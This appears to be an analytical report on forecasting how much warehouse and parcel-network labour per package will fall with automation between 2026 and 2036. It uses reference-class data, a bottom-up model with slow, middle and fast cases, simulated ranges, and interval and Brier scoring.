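Frey and Osborne were estimating what computers could be made to do, "perhaps" over a decade or two, and said they weren't predicting how many jobs would go. Many readers still took their figure to mean that 47% of jobs would disappear, and on that reading it has been badly wrong about hand movers so far. The estimate itself can't be judged before about 2033 because its deadline is so loose, and even then someone would have to decide whether an occupation counts as automated when a machine moves most of the boxes. In a 2016 study for the OECD, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn assessed the separate tasks that workers do, instead of whole occupations, and put only 9% of US jobs at high risk.

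### Which way do the errors lean?

Forecasts of adoption have mostly been too high, including those for driverless postal vehicles and UPS's target for automated buildings. Companies in the surveys made a little under a third of the progress they had expected over five years. At the 2019 to 2024 pace, AI use would take about 17 years to rise from 13% to 62%, though adoption could speed up.

This record is weaker evidence than it seems. MHI asks similar people the same question each year, so the six misses from its surveys aren't independent. The forecasts that held up were also easier to get right than a forecast that most companies will change how they work. ABI's world total counted any warehouse with robots, however few, and Anderson predicted that something difficult would not happen soon.

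None of these forecasts covered labour hours per package, which neither companies nor statisticians projected in a form anyone can check. Slow adoption would make the labour saving smaller than expected, but the job projections can't confirm this because their errors come largely from volume. They underestimated volume, while UPS expected far more parcels than arrived, so a forecaster can't correct both errors with the same discount.

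### Will AI make the next decade different?

Trebilcock gave several reasons why warehouses had waited to automate until 60 years after General Motors put its first robot on a production line. Workers and land were plentiful and fairly cheap. Machines did one thing repeatedly, while orders and products kept changing. A failed automation project could also harm a manager's career more than not automating.

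Better AI directly weakens the third of these. When Trebilcock wrote, warehouses were just starting to pilot robots that pick single items, and by 2025 Amazon's stowing robots were nearly as fast as people. Humanoids could also make retrofits cheaper. According to Forkliftaction's *Logistics and warehousing leads adoption of integrated AI and robotic technology* (2026), the International Federation of Robotics expects AI to spread widely through robotics in five to ten years and says companies often recover their money faster because AI reduces errors and maintenance costs.

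Some spending figures suggest the same. L.E.K. Consulting's *US Warehouse Automation's Next Act* (2026), based on a survey of 200 people who make decisions about warehouse automation, reports that automation levels rose from 2022 to 2025 and that operators are now investing faster.

But people in the industry have announced a turning point before. MHI saw an "inflection point" for investment in 2019, Hampstead saw one for warehouse automation the same year, and MHI announced another in 2022 ("Until now"). The obstacles have hardly changed. In 2022 the lack of a clear business case was the biggest barrier for every technology in the survey, and MHI (2026) still lists difficulty in building one, along with cost, unclear uses and a shortage of skilled staff. A more capable robot does not fix the business case for a warehouse that runs one shift or has four years left on its lease.

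In 2026, 39% of executives rated the impact of robotics as significant or greater, up 16 points from the year before. Yet the share expecting to use robotics within five years fell from 83% to 73%, according to *MHI, Deloitte Publish Report* (2026), and only 32% expected to use humanoids. Ten-point changes are normal in these surveys, so the fall may be noise, but there is no sign of a rush to adopt robots.

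There is similar reason for caution about factories, which have used robots for much longer. Deloitte reports that annual sales of industrial robots have stayed at about 500,000 worldwide since 2021, and expects only modest growth unless companies solve problems with data quality, integration and cyber security. The International Federation of Robotics says humanoid robots have yet to prove reliable and efficient.

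There is a strong case that machines will be able to do more than they could in the past decade, but a much weaker one that companies will buy them faster. Of the technologies whose forecasts can be checked, AI is the one whose adoption executives overestimated most, even though it is easier to install than a robot. About 37% of large American businesses were using AI in early 2026, far below the 62% that supply chain executives had expected for 2024. Forecasters should therefore keep discounting what companies say they will install. The next check comes in 2027, the year by which MHI's survey respondents expected robotics adoption to reach 79%.

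## How can a ten-year forecast be built?

Companies have mostly automated more slowly than they planned, and none of the published forecasts predicted labour hours per package. A forecaster can estimate those hours from how they changed in past decades, or by working up from the labour saved in one building to the saving across a whole network. Each approach can expose mistakes in the other, so it is useful to do both. The forecaster first has to decide exactly what to predict.

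### A question that data can settle

A forecast needs a question more specific than "How much labour will robots save?" so that its answer can be checked. For a large parcel or retail network, the question could be "By what percentage will labour hours per package in the network's US fulfilment centres, sorting hubs and delivery stations fall between 2026 and 2036, if the number of items per package stays the same?"

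The hours should include those worked by agency workers, repair crews and remote helpers. Both years should be full calendar years, so that each includes a Christmas peak.

The choice of base year can determine the forecast. Manual sorting productivity at the Postal Service was 11% higher in 2025 than in 2021, but 27% lower than in 2016. A better base year for UPS would be 2027, because it was still giving up Amazon parcels in 2026.

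The forecaster also has to say which edition of the data the forecast will be judged against. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2025 edition, warehousing output per hour fell by 32% from 2019 to 2024, but the 2026 revision reduced that fall to about 23%. A forecast of a 30% fall would have been off by two points under the 2025 edition and by about seven under the 2026 revision.

No company publishes labour hours per package, so only someone with access to payroll and scanner records could measure them directly. Outsiders need to choose a substitute in advance. For the Postal Service, the Inspector General's figures on parcel-processing hours are a close substitute. For UPS, the best available measure is US pay per package, adjusted for wage rises, though it includes drivers' pay. On that measure, labour per package rose by about 5–6% in 2025, but part of the rise may come from work that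 UPS took back from contractors.

### How fast labour would have to fall

A cut of *x* over *n* years requires labour per package to fall each year by:

yearly fall = 1 − (1 − *x*)^(1/*n*)

The last column of the table assumes that nothing changes for the first four years, the time Walmart took to go from its first Symbotic contract to a wide rollout.

| Cut over ten years | Yearly fall over all ten years | Yearly fall if savings start after year four |
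|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| 25% | 2.8% | 4.7% |
| 35% | 4.2% | 6.9% |
| 50% | 6.7% | 10.9% |

At the Postal Service, hours per package in parcel processing fell about 7% between 2021 and 2025, or 1.8% a year, while it was installing most of its new package sorters. UPS's 2024 target for packages per employee required employees per package to fall 4.7% a year for three years, and the company missed it. A 25% cut in labour per package over ten years would therefore require a faster pace than the Postal Service achieved, for more than twice as long.

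### What happened in past decades

Reference-class forecasting predicts a project's outcome from the results of similar past projects instead of from its own plan. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) traces the idea to psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found in 1979 that people making plans tend to neglect how similar efforts turned out.

Kahneman's example was a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members guessed they would need 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, was then asked about comparable teams. He recalled that about 40% had given up and the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

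Flyvbjerg's method is to choose a class of similar projects, establish the spread of their results, and then place the new project within that spread. In practice, the planner moves their best guess towards the class average and widens the range around it. In Flyvbjerg's data, which came from transport, passenger numbers on new railways averaged 51% below forecast, and 84% of the rail forecasts were wrong by more than 20%.

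Flyvbjerg argues that poor data can't explain errors like these, because honest mistakes would include both overestimates and underestimates, and would shrink as methods improved. He blames optimism, and also deliberate exaggeration by people competing for money.

The longest record for warehouses is the Bureau of Labor Statistics series on output per hour, which runs from 1992 to 2024 in the edition published before the August revision. It contains 23 overlapping ten-year periods. The table shows the change in labour per unit of output over each one.

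| Ten-year periods starting in | Number of periods | Change in labour per unit of output |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–1994 | 3 | 31% to 35% less |
| 1995–2008 | 14 | 1% to 25% less |
| 2009–2014 | 6 | 3% to 100% more |

Labour per unit fell by 14% in the median ten-year period. It fell by at least 25% in only three periods, and never by close to 50%. Couriers did worse, with output per hour rising in only 12 of the 37 years to 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Even in their best ten years, 1996 to 2006, their labour per unit fell by about 29%.

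These figures are a weak guide to labour per package. The 23 periods overlap so much that they amount to barely three separate decades, and the hours include work in buildings whose revenue is missing from the output figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now estimates that warehousing productivity grew by 0.4% a year from 1992 to 2025, a rate that would cut labour per unit by only 4% in a decade.

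Choosing a reference class for the case in it with the largest labour savings would be worse. Amazon's packages per employee, as quoted in Entrepreneur's *Amazon Now Employs Nearly as Many Robots as People in Its Warehouses*, would imply a 95% cut in labour per package in nine years, mostly because Amazon began delivering more parcels itself.

A class of similar automation projects would be a better basis for the forecast than an industry average, but too few have published results. The usable realisation rates for postal programmes range from 30% for the driverless vehicles to 100% for the first sorter expansion. With so few cases, a forecaster has to estimate much of the spread by judgement. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues note in *Reference class forecasting* that questions remain about the method's validity and limits even for large construction projects, which have far more data.

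### From one building to a network

The estimate from below multiplies the saving in one building by the share of volume that moves into such buildings:

future labour per package ÷ present labour per package = *q* × (1 − *g* × *r* × *y*)

Here *g* is the planned cut in labour per package when an operator converts a building, *r* is the realisation rate, and *y* is the share of the network's volume that moves into newly converted buildings over the ten years. *q* covers everything else that changes labour per package, such as better scheduling, plant closures, a faster pace of work or extra handling. A *q* of 0.95 means these changes together cut labour per package by 5%.

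| Input | Slow | Middle | Fast | Where the values come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned saving per building (*g*) | 25% | 40% | 60% | Slow: the invented fulfilment centre. Middle: between Amazon's plans for Stone Mountain and Shreveport. Fast: judgement |
| Realisation rate (*r*) | 40% | 65% | 90% | Judgement, centred near the 62% of planned cuts in processing hours that the Postal Service achieved |
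| Newly converted volume (*y*) | 40% | 60% | 80% | Slow: UPS's recent pace. Others: judgement, guided by the earlier 40-building rollout |
| Everything else (*q*) | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.85 | Slow: judgement. Middle: close to the official long-run trend. Fast: close to what Amazon's plan implies |

Amazon's plans, as reproduced by apicciano, imply up to 36% less labour per item at Stone Mountain and about 50% less at Shreveport. The middle case assumes that each converted building plans a 40% saving and achieves 65% of it, for an actual saving of 26%. Shreveport had reportedly saved about that much by 2024, and the step-by-step formula gave a similar figure for a building with machines at every stage.

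UPS's automated share has recently risen by 3 to 4.5 percentage points a year, according to figures in Digital Commerce 360 and Supply Chain Dive. Those rates would add 30 to 45 points in a decade, so 40% is a reasonable slow case. But UPS has only 31.5% of its volume left to move into automated buildings, so for a network like this *y* has to include buildings that already have sorters and get a new generation of machines.

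These shares are based mostly on how fast companies have converted buildings. Discounting them again because executives are too optimistic in surveys would count the same shortfall twice. The realisation rate should also not be applied to a measured saving, such as Shreveport's 25%, because that figure already reflects any problems that reduced it.

The slow value for *q* allows for extra handling, which has risen by about 14% per package at the Postal Service since 2021. The fast value reflects Amazon's apparent expectation that it would need about 17% less labour per item by 2033 even without the new robots.

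The table shows all three cases for a network that uses three minutes of labour per package today, an invented figure. The last row uses an assumed parcel volume growth of 3% a year, the middle of the 2–4% range that seemed sensible for the market.

| | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving from machines (*g* × *r* × *y*) | 4% | 16% | 43% |
| Labour per package, with everything else | 1% more | 20% less | 52% less |
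| Minutes per package in 2036 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Total hours | 35% more | 8% more | 35% less |

In the middle case, the network saves a fifth of its labour per package and still needs more hours than before.

### Turning three cases into a range

The slow and fast cases are both much less likely than the middle one, because each needs all four inputs to take their slow or fast values together. To estimate how likely each case is, a simulation gives every input a one-in-four chance of its slow value, an even chance of its middle value and a one-in-four chance of its fast value. These chances are also judgements.

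The computer picks a value for each input at random, puts the values into the formula and records the result. One draw might combine a fast saving per building, a slow realisation rate, a middle share of volume and a slow value for everything else, which gives a 10% cut. After 10,000 draws, the computer sorts the results and takes the 1,000th and 9,000th as the ends of a range that contains 80% of the results.

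Four inputs with three values each give only 81 combinations, so a forecaster can calculate their exact probabilities. A simulation with enough random draws would give the same answer. The median result is a 20% cut in labour, and 80% of results lie between 9% and 33%.

That range is too narrow because it treats the inputs as unrelated. They move together, so their errors add up instead of cancelling out. A carrier whose parcel volume falls converts fewer buildings and gets less out of its existing machines, because they stand idle more often. Better robot arms would save more in each building and shorten the payback period, so operators would convert more buildings.

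A simple way to include this is to assume that a quarter of decades are poor, half are ordinary and a quarter are good. In a poor decade, each input is equally likely to take its slow or middle value, and in a good decade, its middle or fast value. Ordinary decades work as before. Each input keeps the same overall chance of being slow, middle or fast, but extreme combinations become more common.

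| Cut in labour per package | Inputs unrelated | Inputs move together |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 20% | 20% |
| Eight results in ten | 9% to 33% | 5% to 36% |
| Nine results in ten | 5% to 36% | 2% to 43% |
| Chance of at least 25% | 32% | 38% |
| Chance of at least 40% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of at least 50% | 0.4% | 2% |

The median stays the same, but the chance of a labour cut of 40% or more rises from about one in thirty to one in thirteen. A planner deciding whether to sign a ten-year lease on a large manual building should care more about that change than about the median.

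### Which input matters most

Changing one input at a time, with the other three at their middle values, gives these results:

| Input changed from slow to fast | Cut in labour per package | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Everything else | 11% to 28% | 17 points |
| Planned saving per building | 14% to 27% | 13 points |
| Realisation rate | 14% to 26% | 11 points |
| Newly converted volume | 15% to 25% | 10 points |

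The largest uncertainty comes from *q*, which covers every change other than automation. Scheduling, closures and extra handling affect every package, while new machines affect only the packages in converted buildings. The order of the inputs partly reflects the ranges chosen, and a forecaster who was sure that only automation would change could set *q* to 1 and remove the first row. But warehousing labour per unit of output has doubled in one decade and fallen by a third in another, so a range of 20 points for *q* does not seem too wide.

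An operator can reduce this uncertainty with data it already has on how many times it handles each package and how long workers wait between batches. It can track both at its manual sites. If hours per package also fall there, something other than the new machines is responsible.

### The rest of the industry

The large networks are unusual. The United States had about 23,850 private warehousing establishments in early 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The industry employs about 1.9 million people, or about 79 per establishment. Many of these buildings run one shift, which makes robot arms hard to justify, as the earlier payback example showed.

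The model needs lower values for operators outside the large automated networks. In the slow, middle and fast cases, the planned saving might be 20%, 30% and 45%, since smaller firms would install fewer kinds of machine, and the newly converted share might be 10%, 25% and 50%. Everything else might range from 10% more labour to 10% less, because many of these warehouses still ship full cases and could move towards single items. All of these values are judgements. With the same realisation rates as before, labour per package rises by 9% in the slow case and falls by 5% in the middle case and 28% in the fast one.

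Suppose that the large automated networks account for 40% of the industry's labour hours, which is another judgement. The industry would then cut labour per package by 11% in the middle case, or by 14% if the networks' share were 60%. The simulated range for the smaller operators runs from 6% more labour to 15% less. If both groups ended up at the same end of their ranges, the industry's range would run from about 1% more labour to 24% less.

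This calculation assumes that each group keeps its share of packages. If parcels move from manual warehouses to automated networks that already use less labour, the industry's average labour per package will fall further even if no buildings are converted.

### Putting the two estimates together

For a large network, the model forecasts a 20% cut in labour over ten years. The median past decade in warehousing gives a cut of 14%, and ten years at the pace of the Postal Service's parcel processing would give 17%. Moving the model's figure halfway towards 14% also produces 17%. The choice to move it halfway is also a judgement. The historical data deserve less trust because they measure the wrong thing, but the model depends on companies' own plans.

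Widening the range in the same way takes it from 5–36% to 0–40%. The lower end allows for another decade like the last one, when official figures showed labour per unit of output rising. The upper end allows for machines better than any in the table of inputs.

| Forecast for 2026–2036 | Large automated network | Whole US industry |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate of labour per package | 17% less | 10% less |
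| Range with an 80% chance | Unchanged to 40% less | 5% more to 25% less |
| Chance of a cut of at least 25% | 30% | 10% |
| Chance of a cut of at least 50% | 5% | 1% |

People who work on robots will probably find these figures too low. No machine in past decades could pick loose items as a person does, and Flyvbjerg concedes that past results can fail to predict unprecedented outcomes and that a reference class is harder to choose for unfamiliar technology. *Delusion and Deception* makes a similar concession but says the outside view is likely to be more accurate for most projects. AI has improved so quickly that warehouse automation could well be one of the exceptions.

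For labour to halve, machines would have to remove 47% of it across the whole network, assuming everything else cuts labour by 5%. With a planned saving of 60% per building, the operator would have to convert 90% of its volume and achieve 88% of that saving. With a planned saving of 80%, it could convert 74% of its volume and achieve 80% of the saving. A forecaster who expects labour to halve must therefore believe that operators will convert nearly every building in ten years, or that machines will soon save far more labour than Amazon planned for Shreveport. Cheap humanoid robots that fit existing workstations could bring about both. To allow for that, the table puts the chance of a halving at 5%, more than double the model's figure.

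The same check can be applied to other people's forecasts, as *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2013) recommends for cost and benefit estimates. Amazon hopes to double sales without growing its workforce, which implies halving labour per item in nine years. The official series shows no past decade with a cut close to that size, and the model produces one only when every input is set to its fast value. Amazon is better placed than anyone else to achieve this, but it still has to show that the plan is achievable.

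### When to change the forecast

The savings won't arrive evenly. The next table assumes that a network converts nothing for two years and then converts the same share of its volume every year, while everything else changes at a steady rate. Labour per package compared with 2026 would be:

| Year | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 1% more | 3% less | 10% less |
| 2031 | 1% more | 8% less | 23% less |
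| 2036 | 1% more | 20% less | 52% less |

A steady fall of 2.2% a year would also reach 20% by 2036, but it would already have reached 6% by 2029. A forecaster who expected that pace would needlessly lower the forecast on seeing the 3% in the middle column. A fall of 10% by 2029 would be much stronger evidence, because the network could hardly achieve that without unusually good machines.

Suppose labour per package has fallen by only 3% by 2031. The forecaster might judge that a result this weak would happen in 60% of poor decades, 20% of ordinary ones and 2% of good ones. Multiplying these by the starting chances of 25%, 50% and 25% gives 15%, 10% and 0.5%. Dividing each by their total, 25.5%, gives updated chances of 59% for a poor decade, 39% for an ordinary one and 2% for a good one. The model's average cut for 2036 then falls from 21% to 14%.

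Few outsiders will see hours per package for a whole network, so they have to watch the inputs:

- **Results from converted buildings.** If Shreveport gets down to half the usual staff, and the next few copies do too, the planned saving and the realisation rate both deserve to rise. A result stuck near 25% would support the middle case.
- **Volume moving into newly converted buildings.** The middle case needs about 7.5 percentage points a year once the rollout is under way. Less than 5 points for two years running would point to the slow case, and 10 or more to the fast one. Packages matter here, because a carrier can raise its automated share by dropping parcels from manual buildings.
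- **Human help per machine.** A lower error rate in robots that sort parcels should move the forecast more than a higher speed.
- **Work outside the machines.** More handlings per package, or more hours on the docks, would raise *q* and could cancel much of what the sorters save.

Some closely watched figures deserve little weight. UPS's cost per package, which Pham reports, can rise because of wages, fuel or empty space on trucks, regardless of how the sorting machines perform. Announcements of new robots, the number of robots a company owns and its holiday hiring also deserve little weight.

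### Scoring the result

Forecasters tend to remember their predictions as more accurate than they were, so before the first result arrives they should write down the ranges, the substitute data and the date when the forecast will be judged. They should keep the original forecast alongside any later revisions.

A range can contain the outcome simply because it is very wide. The interval score therefore adds the width of the range to a penalty for missing, and a lower score is better. For a range given an 80% chance of containing the outcome, the penalty is ten times the distance between the outcome and the nearest end of the range. The forecast of 0–40% scores 40 if the outcome falls inside it. A narrower forecast of 15–25% would score 10 if the true cut was 18%. If the true cut was 8%, it would miss by 7 percentage points and score 10 + 70 = 80.

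For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the cut reaches 25%, the Brier score squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the cut reaches 25% and 0.09 if it doesn't. Someone who took a company plan at face value and said 90% would score 0.01 if it does and 0.81 if it doesn't.

Either score means little unless it is compared with that of a simpler forecast. The simplest assumes that labour per package won't change, and a slightly better one extends the official long-run trend of 0.4% a year. If the model can't beat both over several networks and several years, modelling coverage, realisation rates and rollouts hasn't improved the forecast. One network over one decade isn't enough to test this, because a single outcome depends too much on luck. Checking several networks every year from 2029 would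 give an early answer, although results from the same years are affected by the same economy and so provide less evidence than the same number of independent results.
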